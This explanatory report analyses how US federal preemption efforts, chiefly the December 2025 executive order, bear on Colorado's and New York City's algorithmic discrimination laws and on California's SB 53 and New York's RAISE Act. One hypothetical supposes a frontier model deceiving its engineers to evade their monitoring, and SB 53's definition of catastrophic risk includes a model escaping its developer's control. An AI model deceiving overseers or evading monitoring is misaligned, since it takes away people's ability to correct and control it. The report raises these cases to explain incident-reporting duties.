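# Which state AI laws US preemption campaigns target: frontier safety laws or algorithmic discrimination laws

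## The two kinds of state law and what preemption means

Preemption is the US constitutional rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Since 2025, the White House, members of Congress and parts of the technology industry have tried to use it, or the threat of it, against state AI laws. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most of the binding US rules written for AI come from states and a few cities.

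Discrimination laws cover AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and try to prevent or at least reveal unfair treatment of protected groups. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024, after New York City passed a narrower one on hiring tools in 2021. Frontier safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, because of the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York followed that December. The two groups have very little in common as regulation, although supporters of preemption often speak of a single "patchwork" of state AI rules.

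### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, the Supreme Court recognises two general ways that federal law can preempt state law.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts then decide how far the wording reaches, so a few words can determine whether the statute displaces many state laws or hardly any. For example, ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, displaces state laws that "relate to" such plans. The Supreme Court took this to cover state laws with a "connection with" or a "reference to" a plan, as Thomson Reuters' *Supremacy clause* explains.

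In implied preemption, the statute contains no clause displacing state law, and a court infers the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose. The court may find that Congress has taken over a whole subject and left the states no room (field preemption), or that the two laws conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do (conflict preemption). Preemption requires a federal law, and there is little federal law on AI. For this reason, Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, doubted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that many of the disputed state laws were vulnerable. Bullock added that any company facing real costs from a preempted law could have sued on its own, and knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws as of December 2025.

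That month President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order did not and could not strike them down, although some headlines suggested it had. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, preemption requires federal law, and an order is not a statute. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, gave Vermont's legislators the same advice but added that a federal regulation can preempt state law. If Congress has given an agency power over a subject, a valid rule from that agency can displace state law much as a statute would. An order can therefore lead to preemption if the agency already has that power. An order can also direct government lawyers to go to court or withhold grants. If a state drops its AI law to keep federal money, it has given in to pressure, but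 its law has not been preempted.

Opponents can also challenge state AI laws in court without relying on a federal statute or rule. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that this limits what states may do to that commerce, a doctrine called the "dormant commerce clause". In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held, broadly, that state laws survive unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state business. Critics of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks Colorado's law and the main frontier safety laws would probably survive either test, because weighing the benefits of a safety law is a policy judgement that courts usually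 leave to legislatures. Sehgal also thought a commerce clause challenge would probably fail.

### Discrimination laws: Colorado and New York City

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system is a substantial factor if its output assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. An AI system that scores job applicants may therefore well be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice.

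The act defines this harm, "algorithmic discrimination", as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The words "or impact" cover what lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group in practice. For example, a hiring tool that marks down all applicants with gaps in employment may turn away more mothers than fathers. The definition excludes systems whose sole purpose is to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

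Both developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, which use them on applicants or customers, must use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers must also give their customers documentation on training data, known limitations and bias testing. If a developer learns that a system has probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers.

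Deployers have more duties than developers. They must run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment for each system every year, and again within 90 days after a substantially modified version becomes available. They must tell people about a system before it contributes to a decision about them. When the decision goes against someone, the deployer must give that person the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that does all this is presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general can try to rebut that presumption.

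Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time staff can skip the programme, the assessments and the public statement on their website, on conditions such as not training the system on their own data. They must still give notice and use reasonable care. The act also exempts some systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and banks under equivalent supervision. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so private parties cannot sue under it.

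Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. The legislature delayed the start date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, and later repealed and replaced the act. The 2024 text still matters because the federal campaign targeted it.

New York City's law is much narrower. The text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), covers only automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation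 and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

An audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 requires no specific action whatever the results, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for the audit. Enforcement began in July 2023 and has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and found faults in how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

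### Frontier safety laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill on the largest models. Newsom also convened a working group that year, which published its report in June 2025. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law. California Assembly staff described it as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as the main tool. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

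AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the serious duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

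A large developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The state leaves each company to set its own danger thresholds, but a company can face a penalty for not keeping to them.

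"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring.

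SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers.

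New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law but is now close to a copy of it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to revise it. She signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They replaced the old test for large developers with California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The act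 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Some differences remain. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and that period can start once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their major owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and must share the office's running costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The office can also write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so the law's requirements could expand without another vote. The amended text does not include whistleblower protections.

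Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. Neither law lets an official approve or refuse a model on safety grounds.

Both statutes let the state agency designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty too, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Congress could therefore take over incident reporting without preempting either law. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true under the Supremacy Clause anyway. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

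### The four laws compared

| | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024 text) | NYC Local Law 144 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of systems used in eight kinds of decision | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring or promotion tools | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
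| Roughly how many firms | Thousands, possibly tens of thousands | Hundreds to thousands | About five to fifteen large developers | About the same |
| Harm | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | Disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Same as California |
| Main duty | Reasonable care, yearly impact assessments, notice and appeal | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Same documents, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure filing |
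| Who enforces | State attorney general only | City consumer and worker protection department | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a Financial Services office |
| Maximum penalty | Treated as an unfair trade practice under state consumer law | $1,500 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The statutes don't state how many firms they cover, so the figures here are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the thresholds. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others meet the frontier safety laws' thresholds of a training run above 10^26 operations and half a billion dollars in revenue. A better count should come in 2027, because New York's office has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed. Algorithmic discrimination laws like Colorado's could cover almost any company of some size that uses software to screen applicants,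 tenants or borrowers.

The two kinds of law therefore burden very different organizations. Colorado's act required new paperwork from hospitals, landlords, lenders and shops, most of which do not consider themselves AI companies. The frontier laws require documents from a few very rich companies, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks of this kind. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that state AI laws and bills usually address bias, discrimination and consumer deception, and that catastrophic risk is the exception.

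### An employer and a laboratory

Suppose a logistics company with 400 employees and offices in Denver and New York buys a tool that scores job applications, and its recruiters interview only the applicants with high scores.

In New York the company needs a bias audit before it uses the tool. As a first-time user, it can rely on an audit of other employers' data, which the vendor may have arranged. After that, it can rely on an audit that pools several employers' data only if it has contributed its own. Suppose that after a year the tool has passed 240 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, and the impact ratio for women, their rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. The company must publish that ratio, but Local Law 144 does not require it to stop using the tool. A rejected applicant might be able to use the ratio in a lawsuit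 under ordinary discrimination law. If the company had used the tool for 30 days without an audit, the fine for the missing audit would be at most $500 plus 29 times $1,500, or $44,000.

SB 24-205 as enacted would have required more for the Denver office. The company is too large for the small-business exemption, so it would have had to run a risk programme, assess the tool every year, tell applicants about it beforehand, and give each rejected applicant reasons and a way to appeal. The company would have found a ratio of 0.625 hard to ignore, because the duty of reasonable care covers foreseeable discrimination and it would now have the evidence on file.

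An AI laboratory with $3 billion in revenue might use 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run, just under the threshold. If it then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes the system a frontier model.

The laboratory must publish a framework on its website and, on release day, a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. An ordinary system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, can serve as the report. A month later, its engineers find that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under both laws, even though nobody has been hurt. Once the RAISE Act is in force, the laboratory must report the incident to New York's office within 72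 hours and to California's within 15 days. If the framework promised outside testing before release and the laboratory skipped it, either attorney general could sue. California could recover at most $1 million for that violation, about three hours of the laboratory's revenue, and the model could stay on the market throughout.

### What the campaign might be aiming at

With laws this different in the way, an effort to override "state AI laws" could have any of several objects.

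Discrimination laws may be the real target. The December 2025 order criticises Colorado's act by name and mentions no frontier safety law. WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, as saying the administration would push back on "the most onerous examples of state regulations". "Onerous" describes yearly assessments by thousands of businesses better than a publishing duty for a dozen. If this reading is right, federal lawsuits and blacklists should concentrate on discrimination laws and leave SB 53 largely untouched.

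Alternatively, the campaign's backers may most want to get rid of frontier safety laws, and use Colorado's law as a convenient example because its own governor had doubts about it. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 attacked SB 53 alongside Colorado's act and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed version dropped that passage. Bullock judged that this lowered the chance of SB 53 becoming a target from "virtually certain" to "merely probable", which is still above even odds. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, took the order as a threat. In Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), he called it "absurd" for Trump to think he could turn the Justice and Commerce departments against states' rights. Industry spending against frontier bills would support this reading, as would federal bills that displace rules on building models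 but leave civil rights law alone.

The simplest possibility is that the campaign targets every state AI law and that speakers name particular laws only as examples. Sacks's promise to protect "kid safety" counts against the most extreme version of this view, though the exception for children may be meant more to win votes than to uphold a principle. Laws that belong to neither group, such as those on deepfakes or on chatbots that pose as people, are a good test, since a campaign against all state AI regulation would target them too. A Justice Department lawyer, an investor in AI companies and a senator drafting a bill may also each have a different state law in mind.

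## Which laws the December 2025 executive order names and which it reaches

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It began as a six-page draft, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which leaked on November 19, a day after Trump complained online about "overregulation by the States". *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that a White House spokesperson dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation. *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (Axios, 2025) reported that the text was still in flux.

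For three weeks, the draft order was "apparently paused", according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). After Congress left preemption out of the annual defense policy bill, despite heavy pressure from the White House and the tech industry, Trump signed a version close to the draft. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that populist Republicans had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week, without success.

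### What changed between the draft and the signed order

Both versions open with a "Purpose" section, which sets out the president's complaints and gives no instructions. In the draft, this section attacked two state laws. It described SB 53 as a burdensome "disclosure and reporting law" that rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and claimed that Colorado's act might force developers to build DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models. It blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who spread fear of AI to bend regulation to companies' advantage.

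*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the signed text in the Federal Register, singles out only one state law, Colorado's act. It drops the draft's attack on SB 53 and its references to catastrophic risk and regulatory capture. It keeps, in slightly milder words, the complaint that Colorado's act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

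Bullock thinks most of the other edits were stylistic. A few could still help SB 53. The draft told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with the policy in section 1, the same section that ridiculed SB 53, so Commerce could hardly have left SB 53 out. The signed order refers instead to section 2, a single sentence about keeping US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It also tells Commerce to identify "onerous" laws, and only states with onerous laws on the list are to lose broadband money. California could argue that SB 53 isn't onerous because the big developers were already publishing documents like those it requires. Commerce would be free to disagree, since the order defines neither "onerous" nor "State AI law".

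The two instructions that most directly threaten frontier safety laws have the same wording in the draft and the signed order. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, and the Commerce Department must list laws that unconstitutionally make companies "disclose or report information". Both instructions closely match the draft's description of SB 53.

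### Why the White House may have dropped SB 53

The White House appears to have given no public reason for the deletion, so every explanation is an inference. Bullock points out that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took catastrophic risks quite seriously, and that the draft's dismissal of them would have been a sharp change in position. An official might have noticed the contradiction and deleted the passage.

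Industry may also have influenced the decision not to single out SB 53. In *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a compromise with industry support. He warns that undoing it could break a fragile peace between the two camps in AI policy and leave companies worse off. If the large developers had told the White House the same thing, it would have had good reason not to single out the law, but there is no public evidence that they did.

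Preemption also had opponents on the right. One of them, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, often warns about rogue superintelligence and could easily have attacked a presidential order that called such fears speculative.

The least dramatic explanation, that somebody toned down the whole section, also fits the edits best. The regulatory capture accusation, the explicit mention of DEI and a line about "over 1,000 AI bills" all disappeared along with SB 53. This doesn't explain why Colorado's act stayed in, but Colorado was probably the safer example because its governor disliked the act and the legislature had already delayed it.

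The deletion is weak evidence that the White House had stopped objecting to frontier safety laws. A fact sheet released with the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes a patchwork of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". It also repeats, almost word for word, the draft's line about the most restrictive states dictating national policy. It names California alongside Colorado, but claims that both are considering making companies "insert left-wing ideology" into AI, which nothing in SB 53 does.

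### Lawsuits and the Commerce Department's list

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgement. It can challenge both frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws, and doesn't have to wait for the Commerce Department to list a law first.

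The interstate commerce argument was developed with frontier safety laws in mind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz laid it out in September 2025 and, according to Bullock, argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to deliver the promised safety benefits. Three days before the signing, David Sacks made a related argument in a post on X, quoted by the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025). He wrote that a model developed in one state, trained in another and run in a third is "clearly interstate commerce". This description fits an AI laboratory much better than a Denver employer choosing between local applicants.

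Frontier safety laws may still be well placed to survive legal challenges. *Pike v. Bruce Church*, the precedent that opponents of state AI laws prefer, concerned an Arizona rule that would have required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Bullock notes that the Court stressed that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation.

A successful lawsuit might block only part of a law. Tyler Bridegan, a former official in the Texas attorney general's office, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that courts are more inclined to block particular provisions than entire statutes. For example, a court could block California's requirement to publish a safety framework but leave its incident reporting requirement in place.

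Section 4 gave Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish its evaluation of state AI laws. Commerce must identify onerous laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, the evaluation must cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

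The "truthful outputs" part of section 4 is aimed at discrimination laws. It cannot plausibly reach SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they don't regulate what a model tells its users.

The order's disclosure wording reaches both kinds of law. Courts have held that the First Amendment limits what governments can force people to say, and frontier safety laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. A requirement to write a safety framework is probably easier to challenge than a requirement to report incidents, because in a framework the company has to set out its own views on which dangers are serious, whereas an incident report is mostly a statement of fact. Colorado's act also required disclosures, such as developers' documentation for customers and deployers' notices to applicants. The word "deployers" in section 4 can only matter for laws like Colorado's, since the frontier laws bind only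 developers.

The order lets Commerce decide, in consultation with Sacks and other White House officials, which disclosure duties are unconstitutional. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work at the department, told IAPP he expected politics to drive those decisions more than legal or technical analysis.

It is less clear whether the order covers New York City's Local Law 144. The law compels disclosure by requiring published bias audits, but it is a city law, and the order refers only to "State" AI laws. Courts usually treat city ordinances like state laws in preemption cases, so the Justice Department could argue that the order covers them too.

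### Broadband money and other grants

Section 5(a) makes states with AI laws that Commerce lists as onerous ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress created the $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The non-deployment money is the part of their shares that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, before the administration withdrew its approval for those uses in June 2025. Bullock cites an estimate that it comes to more than $21 billion.

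This penalty applies to the whole state, whatever kind of law put the state on the list. If Commerce listed California for a law on another subject, the state would be ineligible, and adding SB 53 would cost it no further BEAD money. But adding SB 53 would make the money harder to recover, because California would have to deal with both laws.

Section 5(b) is broader. It directs every federal agency to assess whether it can attach conditions to its discretionary grants. A state could then have to refrain from passing an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy or, if it already has one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The law need not be on the Commerce list. More than a quarter of the roughly one trillion dollars that the federal government gives state and local governments each year is discretionary, but agencies probably cannot attach such conditions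 to most of it.

Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect what states do, because even a long delay in funding could deter legislators. Small rural states need the broadband money, while California and New York can better afford to lose it and keep their laws. Section 5 is therefore more likely to stop a third or fourth state from copying SB 53 than to make California repeal it. Governor Hochul of New York still complained that the White House was putting at risk hundreds of millions of dollars for rural communities.

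It is unclear whether these conditions would be legal. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. States could make similar arguments about AI. But the statute behind BEAD exempts the program's decisions from the usual law on agency procedure, and suits under the statute succeed only if there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. The conditions also require a connection between AI laws and broadband. The connection given in the order is that fragmented state rules threaten network construction. Bullock finds this implausible because requiring an AI laboratory to publish information on its website does not prevent an internet provider from laying cable in California.

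### A federal disclosure standard

Section 6 is the clause most relevant to frontier safety laws. It tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal standard for what developers must report and disclose about AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, presumed from the draft that those laws were SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A standard might also affect the documentation that Colorado's act required developers to give their customers, but most of that act is about how businesses use AI systems in decisions.

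The instruction is weak. The FCC chairman only has to open a proceeding, and has 90 days to do so after Commerce publishes its list, so any delay at Commerce delays the FCC as well. Elliot Tarloff, a former FCC official, told IAPP the commission would probably begin with a notice of inquiry, which asks for comments without proposing a rule.

Any rule would also need a basis in a federal statute, and Tarloff could not think of one. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, has called the attempt to extend the act to AI models "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

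Singer was more optimistic about a federal standard. He thought a national system for reporting incidents was the order's most likely result, because SB 53 lets a federal standard substitute for the state's reporting duty. The federal standard must be at least as strict as the state's, so a qualifying FCC standard would spare companies some duplicate reports but would not lighten the reporting duty. A weaker standard could displace California's rules only if the FCC had the power to preempt them, which it probably lacks.

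### The "truthful outputs" argument against Colorado

Section 7 targets discrimination laws. It gives the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement on when the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Colorado prohibits AI systems from having an unlawful differential impact on protected groups. An accurate system may give different results for different groups because the groups differ on average in the data. To avoid liability, the developer changes the results, which makes them false. Presenting false results to consumers is deceptive, and federal law bans deception. A company can't obey both laws, so federal law overrides Colorado's.

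The weakest step is the claim that Colorado's act required false results. The act prohibited only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so Bullock argues that it could require a false output only if some other valid law already required one. The act also required developers to use reasonable care and write a long list of documents, but none of its provisions dictated what a system should output.

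In the earlier example, a hiring tool passed 40% of men and 25% of women. Suppose the difference arises because the tool marks down people with career breaks. If career breaks are a poor predictor of job performance, the employer can make the scores more accurate by ignoring them. If they do predict performance, the employer may have a defence under federal employment law, which allows some practices with a disparate impact when they are job-related and necessary for the business. If a court accepted this defence, the impact would be lawful and therefore outside Colorado's definition. The act doesn't require the tool to produce a false score in either case.

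The later steps have problems too. A practice is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company that explains how it adjusted its scores may not mislead anyone, and Colorado's act required extensive explanation. A policy statement usually cannot preempt a state law by itself, although lawyers can cite it in court. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the FTC suggested almost the opposite, that selling a racially biased algorithm could be an unfair or deceptive practice.

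The argument is stronger in a more modest form: developers often cannot tell in advance which impacts a court would find unlawful, so a cautious company might make accurate results less accurate to be safe. Sacks made a related point on television a few days after the signing, according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He complained that Colorado's act made the developer liable as well as the business making the decision, and asked how developers could know every way customers would use their models. The act covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks, which partly answers his objection, but "reasonably foreseeable" is vague enough to make a company nervous. Bullock, who rejects the deception theory, still considers Colorado's act "a pretty bad law". These flaws are a reason for Colorado to rewrite the act, as it later did, but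 they do not create a conflict with the FTC Act.

Trump and Sacks both illustrated their case with "Black George Washington", a reference to images by Google's Gemini model that inaccurately showed historical figures as ethnically diverse. The images appeared in early 2024, before Colorado passed its act. The act covered decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like, so it would not normally have applied to a picture of Washington.

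### The exceptions in section 8

Section 8 directs Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. Under Section 8(b), which was not in the leaked draft, the recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own procurement and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

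Neither frontier safety nor discrimination is on this list. Sacks and Kratsios could have added either under the open-ended last item without a new order, though the order's attack on Colorado makes adding discrimination much less likely. The procurement exception could also preserve a small part of both kinds of law. A state could still require bias audits for software that its own agencies use, or buy models only from developers that publish a safety framework.

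Commentators disagreed about how far the exceptions go. Pfefferkorn (2025), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought the order appeared to direct the executive branch not to interfere with state action against AI-generated child abuse material, and perhaps with state action on online child safety in general. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* objects that section 8(b) covers only the proposal to Congress and does not stop the federal government from suing a state or withholding its grants. The wording supports the second reading. Even if section 8(b) were broader, a state could not rely on it in court, because under section 9 nobody can enforce the order against the federal government.

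Adding frontier safety to the list of exceptions would therefore have kept it out of the White House's preemption proposal, but SB 53 would still have been open to a lawsuit. Congress could also have ignored the exception and written its own.

| Clause | Who acts | Can it reach discrimination laws? | Can it reach frontier safety laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3: lawsuits | Justice Department | Yes | Yes |
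| Section 4: laws altering "truthful outputs" | Commerce Department | Yes, if Commerce accepts the White House's reading of them | No |
| Section 4: unconstitutional disclosure duties | Commerce Department | Yes: notices and documentation | Yes: frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| Section 4: other "onerous" laws | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes |
| Section 5(a): BEAD money | Commerce Department | If listed as onerous | If listed as onerous |
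| Section 5(b): other grants | All agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Section 6: federal disclosure standard | FCC | Only at the edges | Yes, these are the likely target |
| Section 7: statement on deception | FTC | Yes, these are the target | No |
| Section 8: proposal to Congress | White House | Yes, unless added to the exceptions | Yes, unless added to the exceptions |

### What officials said about their targets

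*Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Sacks promised at the signing to fight only the most onerous state laws. He gave children's safety as his only example of laws that officials would leave alone, and made no such promise about frontier safety.

Sacks justified the order by the number of state AI bills. He said there were more than 1,000, that over 100 had passed, and that a quarter of them were in California, New York and Illinois. The lobbying and research firm MultiState (2025) also counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and found that 136 became law. These totals cover every kind of AI law, and frontier safety laws are a tiny share of them. When Trump signed the order, SB 53 was the only frontier safety law enacted, since Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

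The specific examples Sacks gave were discrimination laws. In a post before the signing, he criticised California, Colorado and Illinois for trying to penalise "algorithmic discrimination". On television after it, he cited Colorado again and accused Democratic states of making developers add a "DEI layer" to their models, which he said raised First Amendment concerns. The First Amendment language in section 4 may therefore have been meant for discrimination laws as much as for SB 53.

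Trump talked about states more than laws. IAPP reported that he called California, Illinois and New York "hostile actors". This could be read as a threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although California and New York also had many other AI laws and Illinois had no frontier safety law on the books. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) lists the law on frontier models first among the state protections under threat.

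Trump's main complaint was that AI companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states". Neither Colorado's act nor SB 53 requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

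## What federal agencies and the White House did with the order

The order set deadlines for early 2026, and most agencies missed them. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9. Three documents were due on March 11: the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, its notice tying broadband money to that list, and the Federal Trade Commission's statement on deception. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that none had appeared more than a month after the deadline. The White House sent Congress its proposal for a federal framework in March, but Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

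The White House also pressured state legislators directly, which the order doesn't mention. The best-documented case concerned a frontier safety bill. The one substantive document an agency has produced under the order, a proposed FTC statement, instead targets algorithmic discrimination laws.

| Step | Due | Last known result | Kind of law touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in late June | None so far |
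| Notice tying BEAD money to AI laws | March 11, 2026 | "No final decision" in late June | None so far |
| FTC statement on deception | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, still a proposal on August 31 | Discrimination laws |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in late June | None so far, but frontier safety laws are the likely target |
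| Pressure on state legislators | Not in the order | Utah's HB 286 never reached a floor vote | Frontier safety bill |

### The missing list of onerous laws

The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depend on Commerce's list. In April, Commerce did not answer Axios' questions about the delay, and a White House official promised progress in the "weeks and months ahead". On June 22, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that Commerce had still published neither the list nor the broadband notice. His post appeared on the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a group that favors federal preemption here. The list's absence is well documented only through late June.

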